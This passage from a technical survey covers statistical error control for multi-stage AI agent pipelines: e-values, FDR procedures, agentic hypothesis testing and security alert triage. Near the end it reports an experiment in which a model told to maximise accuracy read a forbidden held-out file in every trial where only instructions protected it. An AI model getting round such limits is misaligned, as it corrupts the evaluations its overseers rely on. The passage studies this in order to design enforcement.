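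A designer who knows which stages share evidence can combine averaging with multiplication. Suppose the detect and investigate stages read the same logs, but in the verify stage the agent phones the owner. The agent can then average the first two values, which gives 8, and multiply by the third, which is 6, to get $8 \times 6 = 48$. This product is valid if the evidence from the call is valid given everything in the logs.

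Combined e-values also need no correction for cases that earlier stages dropped. A dropped case can't lead to a block, so dropping it is equivalent to setting its combined e-value to zero, which can only lower the expectation. The verify stage needed the correction when it reused an e-value on its own, because nothing then accounted for the selection.

### Evidence based on different information

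Even averaging can fail when the e-values are running e-processes. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that an e-process is guaranteed to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null only if the decision to stop uses only the information used to build the e-process.

Their example tests whether a series of ones and zeros, marking days of high and low stock-market volatility, is purely random. One e-process uses only a summary of each day's data (a conformal p-value). They simulated 10,000 random series and stopped each one after five zeros in a row, a pattern visible in the raw data but not in the summaries. The e-process averaged 1.39 at that point, above the limit of 1 that validity requires when the null is true. Averaging it with an e-process built from the raw data therefore doesn't produce a valid e-process.

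A pipeline has the same problem if the detect stage computes its e-process from risk scores and the investigate stage, which reads the full logs, decides when to stop. Choe and Ramdas's remedy is to take the highest value $e^*$ that the less informed process has reached and shrink it with an "adjuster", such as

$$A(e^*) = \frac{e^* - 1 - \ln e^*}{(\ln e^*)^2}.$$

The agent can then average the result with the other e-process. If the detect stage's e-process peaked at 100, its adjusted value is only 4.5. Averaging that with 40 from the investigate stage gives 22, just enough for a block. The adjustment is severe, reducing even a peak of about 950 to 20. They also prove that, in a certain sense, any method that works for all e-processes has to use an adjuster.

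An agent needs no adjustment if it only checks whether one e-process has crossed a threshold. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever crossing it, so extra information about when to stop can't raise that chance. The same is true of p-values that remain valid at all times. The problem arises only when a procedure relies on the expectation of an e-value, as averaging and e-LOND do.

### Testing along a graph

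The stages can also form a graph in which each node is a hypothesis, and the agent tests a node only after rejecting all of its parents, which are more general nulls. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that controls the FDR over such a graph. The procedure tests all the nodes at one depth together before moving down to the next.

For a node $i$ whose parents have all been rejected, the test level is

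$$\alpha_i(r) = \alpha \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{L} \cdot \frac{m_i + r + R_{\text{above}} - 1}{m_i}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of leaves (nodes with nothing below them) in the whole graph, $\ell_i$ is the number of leaves at or below node $i$, $m_i$ is the number of nodes at or below it, and $R_{\text{above}}$ is the number of rejections at earlier depths. If a node has several parents, they share its counts equally. The procedure finds the largest $r$ for which at least $r$ nodes at the current depth have p-values no greater than their levels, and rejects those nodes.

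Suppose the agent examines two accounts and can take three actions on each, with $\alpha = 5\%$. Each account has one parent hypothesis, that no intruder used it, and three leaves, one per action.

| Null hypothesis | p-value, account A | p-value, account B |
|---|---|---|
| No intruder used the account | 0.4% | 3% |
| Ending the session is not warranted | 0.1% | 4% |
| Locking the account is not warranted | 1.5% | 12% |
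| Reversing a payment is not warranted | 30% | 60% |

At the first depth, $\ell_i = 3$, $L = 6$ and $m_i = 4$. For $r = 2$, the level is $5\% \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{5}{4} = 3.1\%$, so the agent rejects both parent hypotheses. For the actions, $\ell_i = m_i = 1$ and $R_{\text{above}} = 2$, so the level is $\frac{5\%}{6}(r+2)$. For $r = 3$ this is 4.2%, and three p-values fall below it, so the agent ends both sessions and locks account A.

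These levels are valid when the p-values are independent or positively dependent, so a parent and its child may share evidence that makes their p-values positively dependent. The earlier retesting problem doesn't arise, because the p-values only need to be valid among all harmless cases, and $L$ counts every leaf in the graph, including those the agent never tests. LORD reserves its budget for the cases that arrive, but its p-values must then be valid for those cases.

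To allow for arbitrary dependence, a reshaping function replaces the count in the numerator with a smaller number, much like LOND's logarithmic correction. With the function Ramdas and colleagues suggest, the agent's only action in this example would be to end the session on account A.

In simulations with independent p-values, DAGGER caught more real cases than LORD on a graph of 494 gene functions, but LORD caught more on the full graph of 4,952. DAGGER also requires the graph in advance and must finish each depth before starting the next, so an agent testing an endless stream of hypotheses would have to work in batches.

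The larger difficulty for a pipeline is that the FDR covers all rejected nodes, and only some of them are actions. In the example, three of the agent's five rejections were actions. If ending the session on account B was the only mistake, 20% of the rejections were false, but 33% of the actions were. If the agent had instead made nine correct findings of intrusion and taken one action, which was wrong, the figures would be 10% and 100%. Looking only at the actions is another filter, which Focused BH can correct for if all the p-values are available at once.

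Katsevich and colleagues also describe a result by Yekutieli that comes close to answering how much control at each stage is worth. Suppose an agent runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level $q$ on the top hypotheses of a tree, then again at level $q$ on the children of each rejected one, and so on through $D$ levels. If the p-values are independent, the FDR among the most specific findings is at most

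$$2\,D\,q\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ depends on the problem, is usually near 1 and never exceeds 1.44. With four levels at 5% each, the limit is about 40%. To guarantee about 5% at the end, each level would have to run at roughly 0.6%.

### Fresh data at each stage

These corrections all deal with evidence that an earlier stage has already used. Another option is to give every stage new evidence. The verify stage could phone the owner, for example, or use only activity recorded after the flag. If the new evidence is independent of the reasons for the flag among cases that should not be blocked, the verify stage's ordinary false positive rate also applies to flagged cases.

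Data from a new source may still not be fresh. The clerk's mailbox rule would appear in any log the agent opened, and a login after the flag would come from the same hotel. New evidence can also take time to arrive, and an intruder may act in the meantime.

If no new evidence exists, a designer can split the old evidence between the stages, but they will then detect fewer takeovers than a single test of all the data. If each stage gets a random half of the usual detector's data, the gap between real and harmless scores shrinks from three standard deviations to about 2.1, and two tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, together catch 47% of takeovers. A single test of all the data would catch 58% at the pair's combined false positive rate of 0.25%. Splitting still saves work, because the agent reads the second half only for flagged cases.

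*STAR* (Lei, Ramdas and Fithian, 2017) splits each p-value instead of the data. In the simplest version, the person or program choosing the cases sees only a masked value, the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. A masked value of 0.01 could mean strong evidence ($p = 0.01$) or none ($p = 0.99$). For a harmless case whose p-value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the two are equally likely, so the chooser can't tell from the masked value which is true.

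The chooser can then remove cases one at a time for any reason at all, such as the masked values, the case notes or a model's hunch. After each removal, a separate program that knows the full p-values computes

$$\frac{2 + 2 \times (\text{remaining cases with } p > 0.5)}{1 + \text{remaining cases}}$$

and stops when this reaches the FDR limit. The agent then acts on every remaining case. A language model could serve as the chooser, and its choices could not break the guarantee.

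However, the p-values must be independent, and the method can't approve a small number of actions. At a 5% limit, it needs at least 39 remaining cases even if none has a p-value above 0.5, so it suits a large clean-up better than a single urgent block.

Each stage should also be calibrated on the queries that earlier stages would actually pass to it. Sun and colleagues do this by running their whole cascade on every query in the stage's certification set.

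### Choosing what to limit

Even a valid FDR limit for executed actions may be the wrong target, because the share of actions that are wrong doesn't reflect how many actions the agent takes or how much harm each one does. Guo, Lynch and Romano (2018), in *A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing*, show that when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level $\alpha$ makes $R$ flags, it uses the same threshold as a Bonferroni test at level $R\alpha$. With 200 blocks and a 5% limit, the agent uses the same threshold as one that allows ten wrong blocks on average.

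The false share also counts every mistake equally. If an agent correctly ends 95 sessions and wrongly erases five laptops, its false share is 5%, the same as if it had wrongly ended five sessions instead. A user whose session is ended can log in again within a minute, but erasing a laptop may permanently destroy work.

| Target | What it limits | Does it survive later filtering? | Where it fits |
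|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | Average share of wrong actions | No | Frequent, cheap, reversible actions |
| False discovery exceedance | Chance that the share passes a set level | No | Actions where one bad batch would be serious |
| Expected number of wrong actions | Average count | Yes | Steady work with a known tolerance for mistakes |
| Expected harm | Average count, weighted by cost | Yes | A mixture of mild and serious actions |
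| FWER | Chance of any wrong action | Yes | Rare actions that nobody can undo |

The last three survive filtering because dropping an action can't add a mistake, provided that the later stage doesn't substitute a more serious action.

*Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Loper, Lei and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to limit the exceedance. The agent starts with a set of flags whose FWER is at most 5%. This set has at least a 95% probability of containing no false flags, so the agent can add a few more on any grounds and still limit the false share. If the first set has 18 flags, the agent can add two and, even if both are false, keep the false share at or below 10% with the same probability.

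A designer can limit the expected number of wrong actions by keeping the sum of the test levels within that limit. An operator who can tolerate two wrong lockouts a month, and expects 20,000 harmless proposals, can test each proposal at 0.01%. The limit holds however the tests depend on one another, provided the levels are fixed in advance, but the usual detector would catch only 24% of takeovers at that level. An operator who can't accept missing the rest needs better evidence or fewer harmless proposals. The limit must also count actions rather than findings, because one mistaken finding about a shared server could lock 200 accounts and be counted as a single error.

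Weights extend this to actions of different severity. If action $i$ costs $c_i$ when it is wrong and the agent tests it at level $\alpha_i$, the expected harm is at most

$$\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i.$$

Suppose a wrongly ended session counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful lockout as 10 and a wrongly erased laptop as 1,000. In a month with 2,000 session tests at the 1% level, 200 lockout tests at the 1% level and ten erasure tests at the 0.1% level, the expected harm is at most $20 + 20 + 10 = 50$ units. The ten erasure tests account for a fifth of that limit, even though their level is a tenth of the others'. Because an expected value can hide a rare disaster, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of any wrongful erasure, which here is at most 1% a month.

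## Agent systems that use these controls, and what they measured

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some companies already use anytime-valid tests to decide whether to release software, and Sadhuka and colleagues have released E-valuator as a Python package. But most agent systems with published error control do research, where they test scientific hypotheses, screen genes, or look for odd behaviour in other AI models. Their error limits apply to findings, so anyone who acts on a finding has to control the errors of that action separately.

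### POPPER: many tests of one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which tests a plain-language claim by looking for evidence against the null hypothesis, the claim's opposite. For the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the null hypothesis is that it does not.

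A design agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the null is true, for example that ZAP70's activity across tissues is unrelated to that of the interleukin-2 genes. The agent sees the names of the available tables and columns but not the data in them. Another language model scores how well the proposal follows from the main null, and POPPER discards proposals with low scores. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value:

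$$e_i = \kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1}, \quad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 1/2$, this is the $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ conversion described earlier. POPPER multiplies the e-values and declares the claim validated once the product reaches $1/\alpha$. In the ZAP70 example, the product passed the threshold of 10 (for $\alpha = 10\%$) in the fourth round.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | Product so far |
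|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated activity across tissues | 0.88% | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of variants that change ZAP70's activity | Test failed | |
| 4 | Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.047% | 30.78 |

The three p-values alone would give a product of about 61, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as a p-value of 1. This is safe because an agent then gains nothing by abandoning a test that is going badly.

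The guarantee requires three assumptions:

- If the main null is true, the null of every individual test is true as well.
- Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the data from earlier rounds, and the agents' training is independent of the data.
- The decision to stop depends only on data already seen.

The product is then an e-process, and POPPER validates a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. The second assumption is harder to justify for public databases, because language models are trained on papers that analysed the same data. POPPER can also count the same evidence twice if two tests use overlapping data, as the agent did with the payroll clerk's mailbox rule.

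Huang and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling columns of data so that the claims were no longer true. The table gives results at a 10% limit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. DiscoveryBench contains published findings from six fields.

| Method | False claims validated, DiscoveryBench | False claims validated, interleukin-2 | True claims validated, DiscoveryBench | True claims validated, interleukin-2 |
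|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's combined test | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Self-Refine | 11.7% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
| ReAct | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

Fisher's combined test merges the agents' p-values, and requires that the p-values be independent and their number be fixed in advance. Self-Refine and ReAct are general methods for running an agent and have no statistical control. They made few errors on interleukin-2 mainly because they rarely validated anything.

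The second row shows the results when the agent is allowed to pick irrelevant tests. Suppose a gene has no influence on interleukin-2 but is most active in immune cells. A test of whether it is more active there than elsewhere will give a tiny p-value. That p-value is valid for the test's own null hypothesis, but POPPER would wrongly count it as evidence that the gene regulates interleukin-2. Shuffling the data removes many real but unrelated patterns that such a test could find, so irrelevant tests may do more harm on real data.

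A language model performs the relevance check. It rated 85% of 90 proposals as strongly implied by the main null, while human raters passed 77%. The choice of model mattered more. POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims with Claude 3.5 Haiku running the agents, compared with 3.1% with OpenAI's o1. Both used the same threshold, so Haiku must have produced many irrelevant or invalid tests. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common cause was a misread p-value (36%), and 17% involved a test that did not follow from the main null.

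POPPER limits the false-alarm rate for one hypothesis at a time. If a laboratory ran it on 1,000 claims, 50 of them true, it would validate about 78 false claims and 29 true ones at the interleukin-2 error rates. The laboratory could apply e-BH to the final e-values, but ZAP70's e-value of 30.78 would then pass only if at least 325 of the claims passed. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which agents not only reanalyse existing data but also design new experiments to tell rival explanations apart.

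### Searching for patterns in a model's behaviour

e-BH does limit errors across a whole set of findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used it with agents that search for patterns in another model's outputs, such as a tendency to draw right-handed people or to write longer recipes in French than in English. An agent can easily mistake a few striking examples for a pattern.

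They first ran five search methods that had no statistical test and reported whatever the agent judged to be a pattern. Then they split each method's query budget in half, using one half to search and the other to test the candidate patterns on new outputs. They used e-BH to select which candidates to report, with the false discovery rate (FDR) limited to 10%. They estimated the actual FDR by running 100 more queries on each reported pattern.

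| Search method | FDR, text tasks | FDR, image tasks | With e-BH, text | With e-BH, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Fixed list of queries | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Fixed list, repeated samples | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Adaptive search for edge cases | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Investigator with a research log | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

Using e-BH also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. On the text tasks, for example, the investigator's true discoveries fell from 4.0 to 3.0 per run. Some image results still exceeded the FDR limit. On the handedness task, the FDR for asking the model about itself was 29% even after e-BH. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were not valid, testable claims, a problem e-BH can't correct.

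Part of the lost power comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the agent may test 40, e-BH at a 10% limit reports five of them only if each has an e-value of at least $40/(5 \times 0.1) = 80$. If the designer had known that the agent would test only ten, the threshold would have been 20. The paper's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested.

This would normally break the guarantee, because an agent could stop adding hypotheses whenever a false one happened to look promising. DISCO prevents this by restricting the search. The part of the agent that chooses the next hypothesis sees only which broad range each e-process is in, not the target model's outputs. In the experiments, a hypothesis also left the search after three rounds of testing or once its e-process reached 50. If false hypotheses have a known distribution of p-values and the target model keeps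 no memory between queries, then

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\,E_A + \bar{K}\,P_H.$$

Here $E_A$ is the largest expected e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, for a false hypothesis whose e-value has not reached 50. $P_H$ is the chance that a false hypothesis's e-value does reach 50, and $\bar{K}$ is the maximum number of hypotheses. Ville's inequality guarantees only that $P_H$ is at most 2%, which would make the last term 80% for 40 hypotheses. Madras and colleagues therefore calculate $P_H$ by simulation. In their experiments, which used a version of the bound computed after each run, the corresponding term averaged about 3%. In some runs, the agent could see the exact e-values, which made the bound looser.

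DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per run on text and 6.9 on images, with an estimated FDR of at most 1%. A similar search with the number of hypotheses fixed in advance made 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO also found more than any of the five uncontrolled methods with the same query budget, so controlling errors need not reduce discoveries if the search uses its queries well.

An uncorrected rule also had an FDR of about 1% in these tests, probably because most of the patterns it reported were real. This rule reported a pattern as soon as that pattern's e-process reached 10. In a synthetic search where real patterns were sparse, it exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO stayed within it.

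DISCO's limit on the share of false patterns applies to the final list of reported patterns as a whole. If a team retrains the model to remove only the three most alarming patterns, the share of false ones among those three can exceed the limit.

### Keeping the agent away from the evidence

An agent can defeat any of these procedures if it can influence how its findings are tested. *CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose which genes to measure but not judge the results. A separate program reads the measurements, multiplies each gene's likelihood ratios, and applies e-BH to every gene registered at the start. Unmeasured genes get an e-value of 1. The program also caps each likelihood ratio to limit how much a corrupted measurement can contribute.

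In simulations with 6,000 genes, 10% of measurements corrupted and a 10% FDR limit, the system made 246 true discoveries on average and almost no false ones. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure made 507 true discoveries and 301 false ones, an FDR of 37%. The system's guarantee covers the final list and assumes that each measurement has at most a 10% risk of corruption, regardless of what happened earlier. When Chen and colleagues made corruption affect either a whole campaign or none of it, at the same average rate, the FDR rose from about 0.01% to 4.7%, which was still below the limit even though the theorem no longer applied.

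*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, by Karen Sargsyan, builds a similar separation into the orchestrator, the program that runs the agent. The agent proposes improvements to a machine-learning model and writes the code for them. It can test a proposal only through one operation in the orchestrator, which computes the LORD level, compares the p-value with that level and updates the error budget.

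Sargsyan proved LORD's mFDR limit in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof uses the earlier budget argument that the test levels never add up to more than $\alpha \max(R,1)$. Another Lean proof establishes a limit on the FDR itself, but only if the levels don't depend on earlier discoveries. For LORD with its rewards, the FDR limit still relies on Javanmard and Montanari's pen-and-paper proof. All these limits are for a number of tests fixed in advance, so they don't cover an agent that decides when to stop.

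The proof identifies four conditions that an implementation must meet.

| Condition | How the system meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Null p-values are uniform | A fixed program, not the agent, runs a permutation test on held-out data | Assumed, with experimental support |
| Each test level depends only on past results | The orchestrator's type system gives the calculation no access to later p-values | Enforced by construction |
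| Each null p-value is independent of past decisions | Every hypothesis has its own held-out data | Enforced if the agent's code can't read that data |
| The levels stay within the budget | Computer-checked proofs, including one for rounded arithmetic | Proved, given a small safety margin |

The last condition can fail because computers round decimal numbers. Sargsyan found a case in which a test level exceeded the available wealth by about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. The error is harmless in practice, but it shows that a proof for exact numbers does not automatically apply to the program.

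In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were real effects, testing each at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate (FDR) of 41% and detected 64% of the real effects. LORD with a target FDR of 5% gave an FDR of 1.1% and detected 29%.

That simulation used valid p-values. A case study of five proposed improvements to a wine classifier shows the effect of invalid ones. A common t-test, which treated thirty overlapping splits of the data as independent, gave three proposals p-values below 0.01%, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid permutation test on held-out data gave the same three proposals p-values of 12.5% or more, so none passed. When Sargsyan compared equally good models at a nominal 5% false alarm rate, the t-test raised false alarms 37% of the time and the permutation test 4.9%. On a larger dataset, the system using valid p-values accepted all three real improvements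 and rejected both false ones.

The agent itself can also violate the independence condition. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to maximise accuracy and to load any held-out data it could find. When only instructions protected the held-out file, the model's code read it in every usable trial. When the code ran in a sandbox that removed the file, it never succeeded in reading it. The orchestrator does not yet run the sandbox, and giving every hypothesis its own held-out data requires more data as the number of hypotheses grows.

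### Alert triage without an error limit

Security pipelines usually have no such budget. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured false positives at successive points in a pipeline, using a simulated company with known attacks. Detectors produce signals, a fusion stage combines signals about related accounts and devices into alerts, and a language model closes the alerts it classifies as harmless. Analysts make the final decision, so a false alarm takes up their time but doesn't directly cause an action.

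| Pipeline | False positives per day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detection rules | 4,640 | 73% |
| Rules tuned to the company | 62 | 60% |
| Tuned rules with fusion | 19 | 71% |
| Complete pipeline, before the language model | 17.8 | 61% |
| Complete pipeline, after Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 61% |

The stages before the language model removed most of the false positives, although the last two rows come from different simulated periods than the first three.

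Letting the model judge every alert was much riskier. Gemini 4, placed after a simpler fusion stage, cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 per day but also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected. To avoid this, the complete pipeline sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when its stated confidence is at least 90%. Of the 127 attacks the pipeline detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The model lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations. The confidence rule had no effect on the small models that Canale fine-tuned, because they gave 90% confidence to every answer.

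These are measured averages, and nothing in the pipeline limits them. Canale tried to limit false positives to ten per day. It set the fusion stage's thresholds on three simulated companies, then tested them on seven others. The average stayed between 8.7 and 11 per day, but each of the better pipelines exceeded ten at two to four of the seven test companies.

The simulation also contained about 46 attacks per day. If a company faced one attack per day and the false positives stayed the same, the complete pipeline would raise nearly ten false alarms for every attack it found.

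An agent's review of its own decisions can add false alarms when the same model does both. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents running on GPT-4.1, now an old model, on 1,247 replayed alerts, 225 of them from attacks. One agent investigated each alert and then reviewed its own decision. The review raised its false positives from 8 to 65 among the 1,022 harmless alerts, mostly without new evidence. Another agent's review reduced the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

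Their own system, AIDA, separates these roles. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides. The judge reversed 31 verdicts, all of them wrong escalations of harmless alerts. The published precision and recall imply that 12 false alarms remained, so the investigator must have raised 43. The judge therefore let through 28% of the investigator's false alarms but escalated none of the other 979 harmless alerts, which means it wrongly escalated 1.2% of all 1,022. If the judge had made errors at that same overall rate but independently of the investigator, only about half a false alarm would have survived on average.

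AIDA caught 97% of the attack alerts, and 95% of its escalations were correct. The 95% depends on the share of alerts that came from attacks, which was 18% in this sample. Ndichu and colleagues cite a base rate of 0.01% from a real operations centre, where the same error rates would produce about 121 false escalations for every correct one. They also found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey had tested a system in production or in the field, so the false alarm rates of most triage systems in real use remain unknown.
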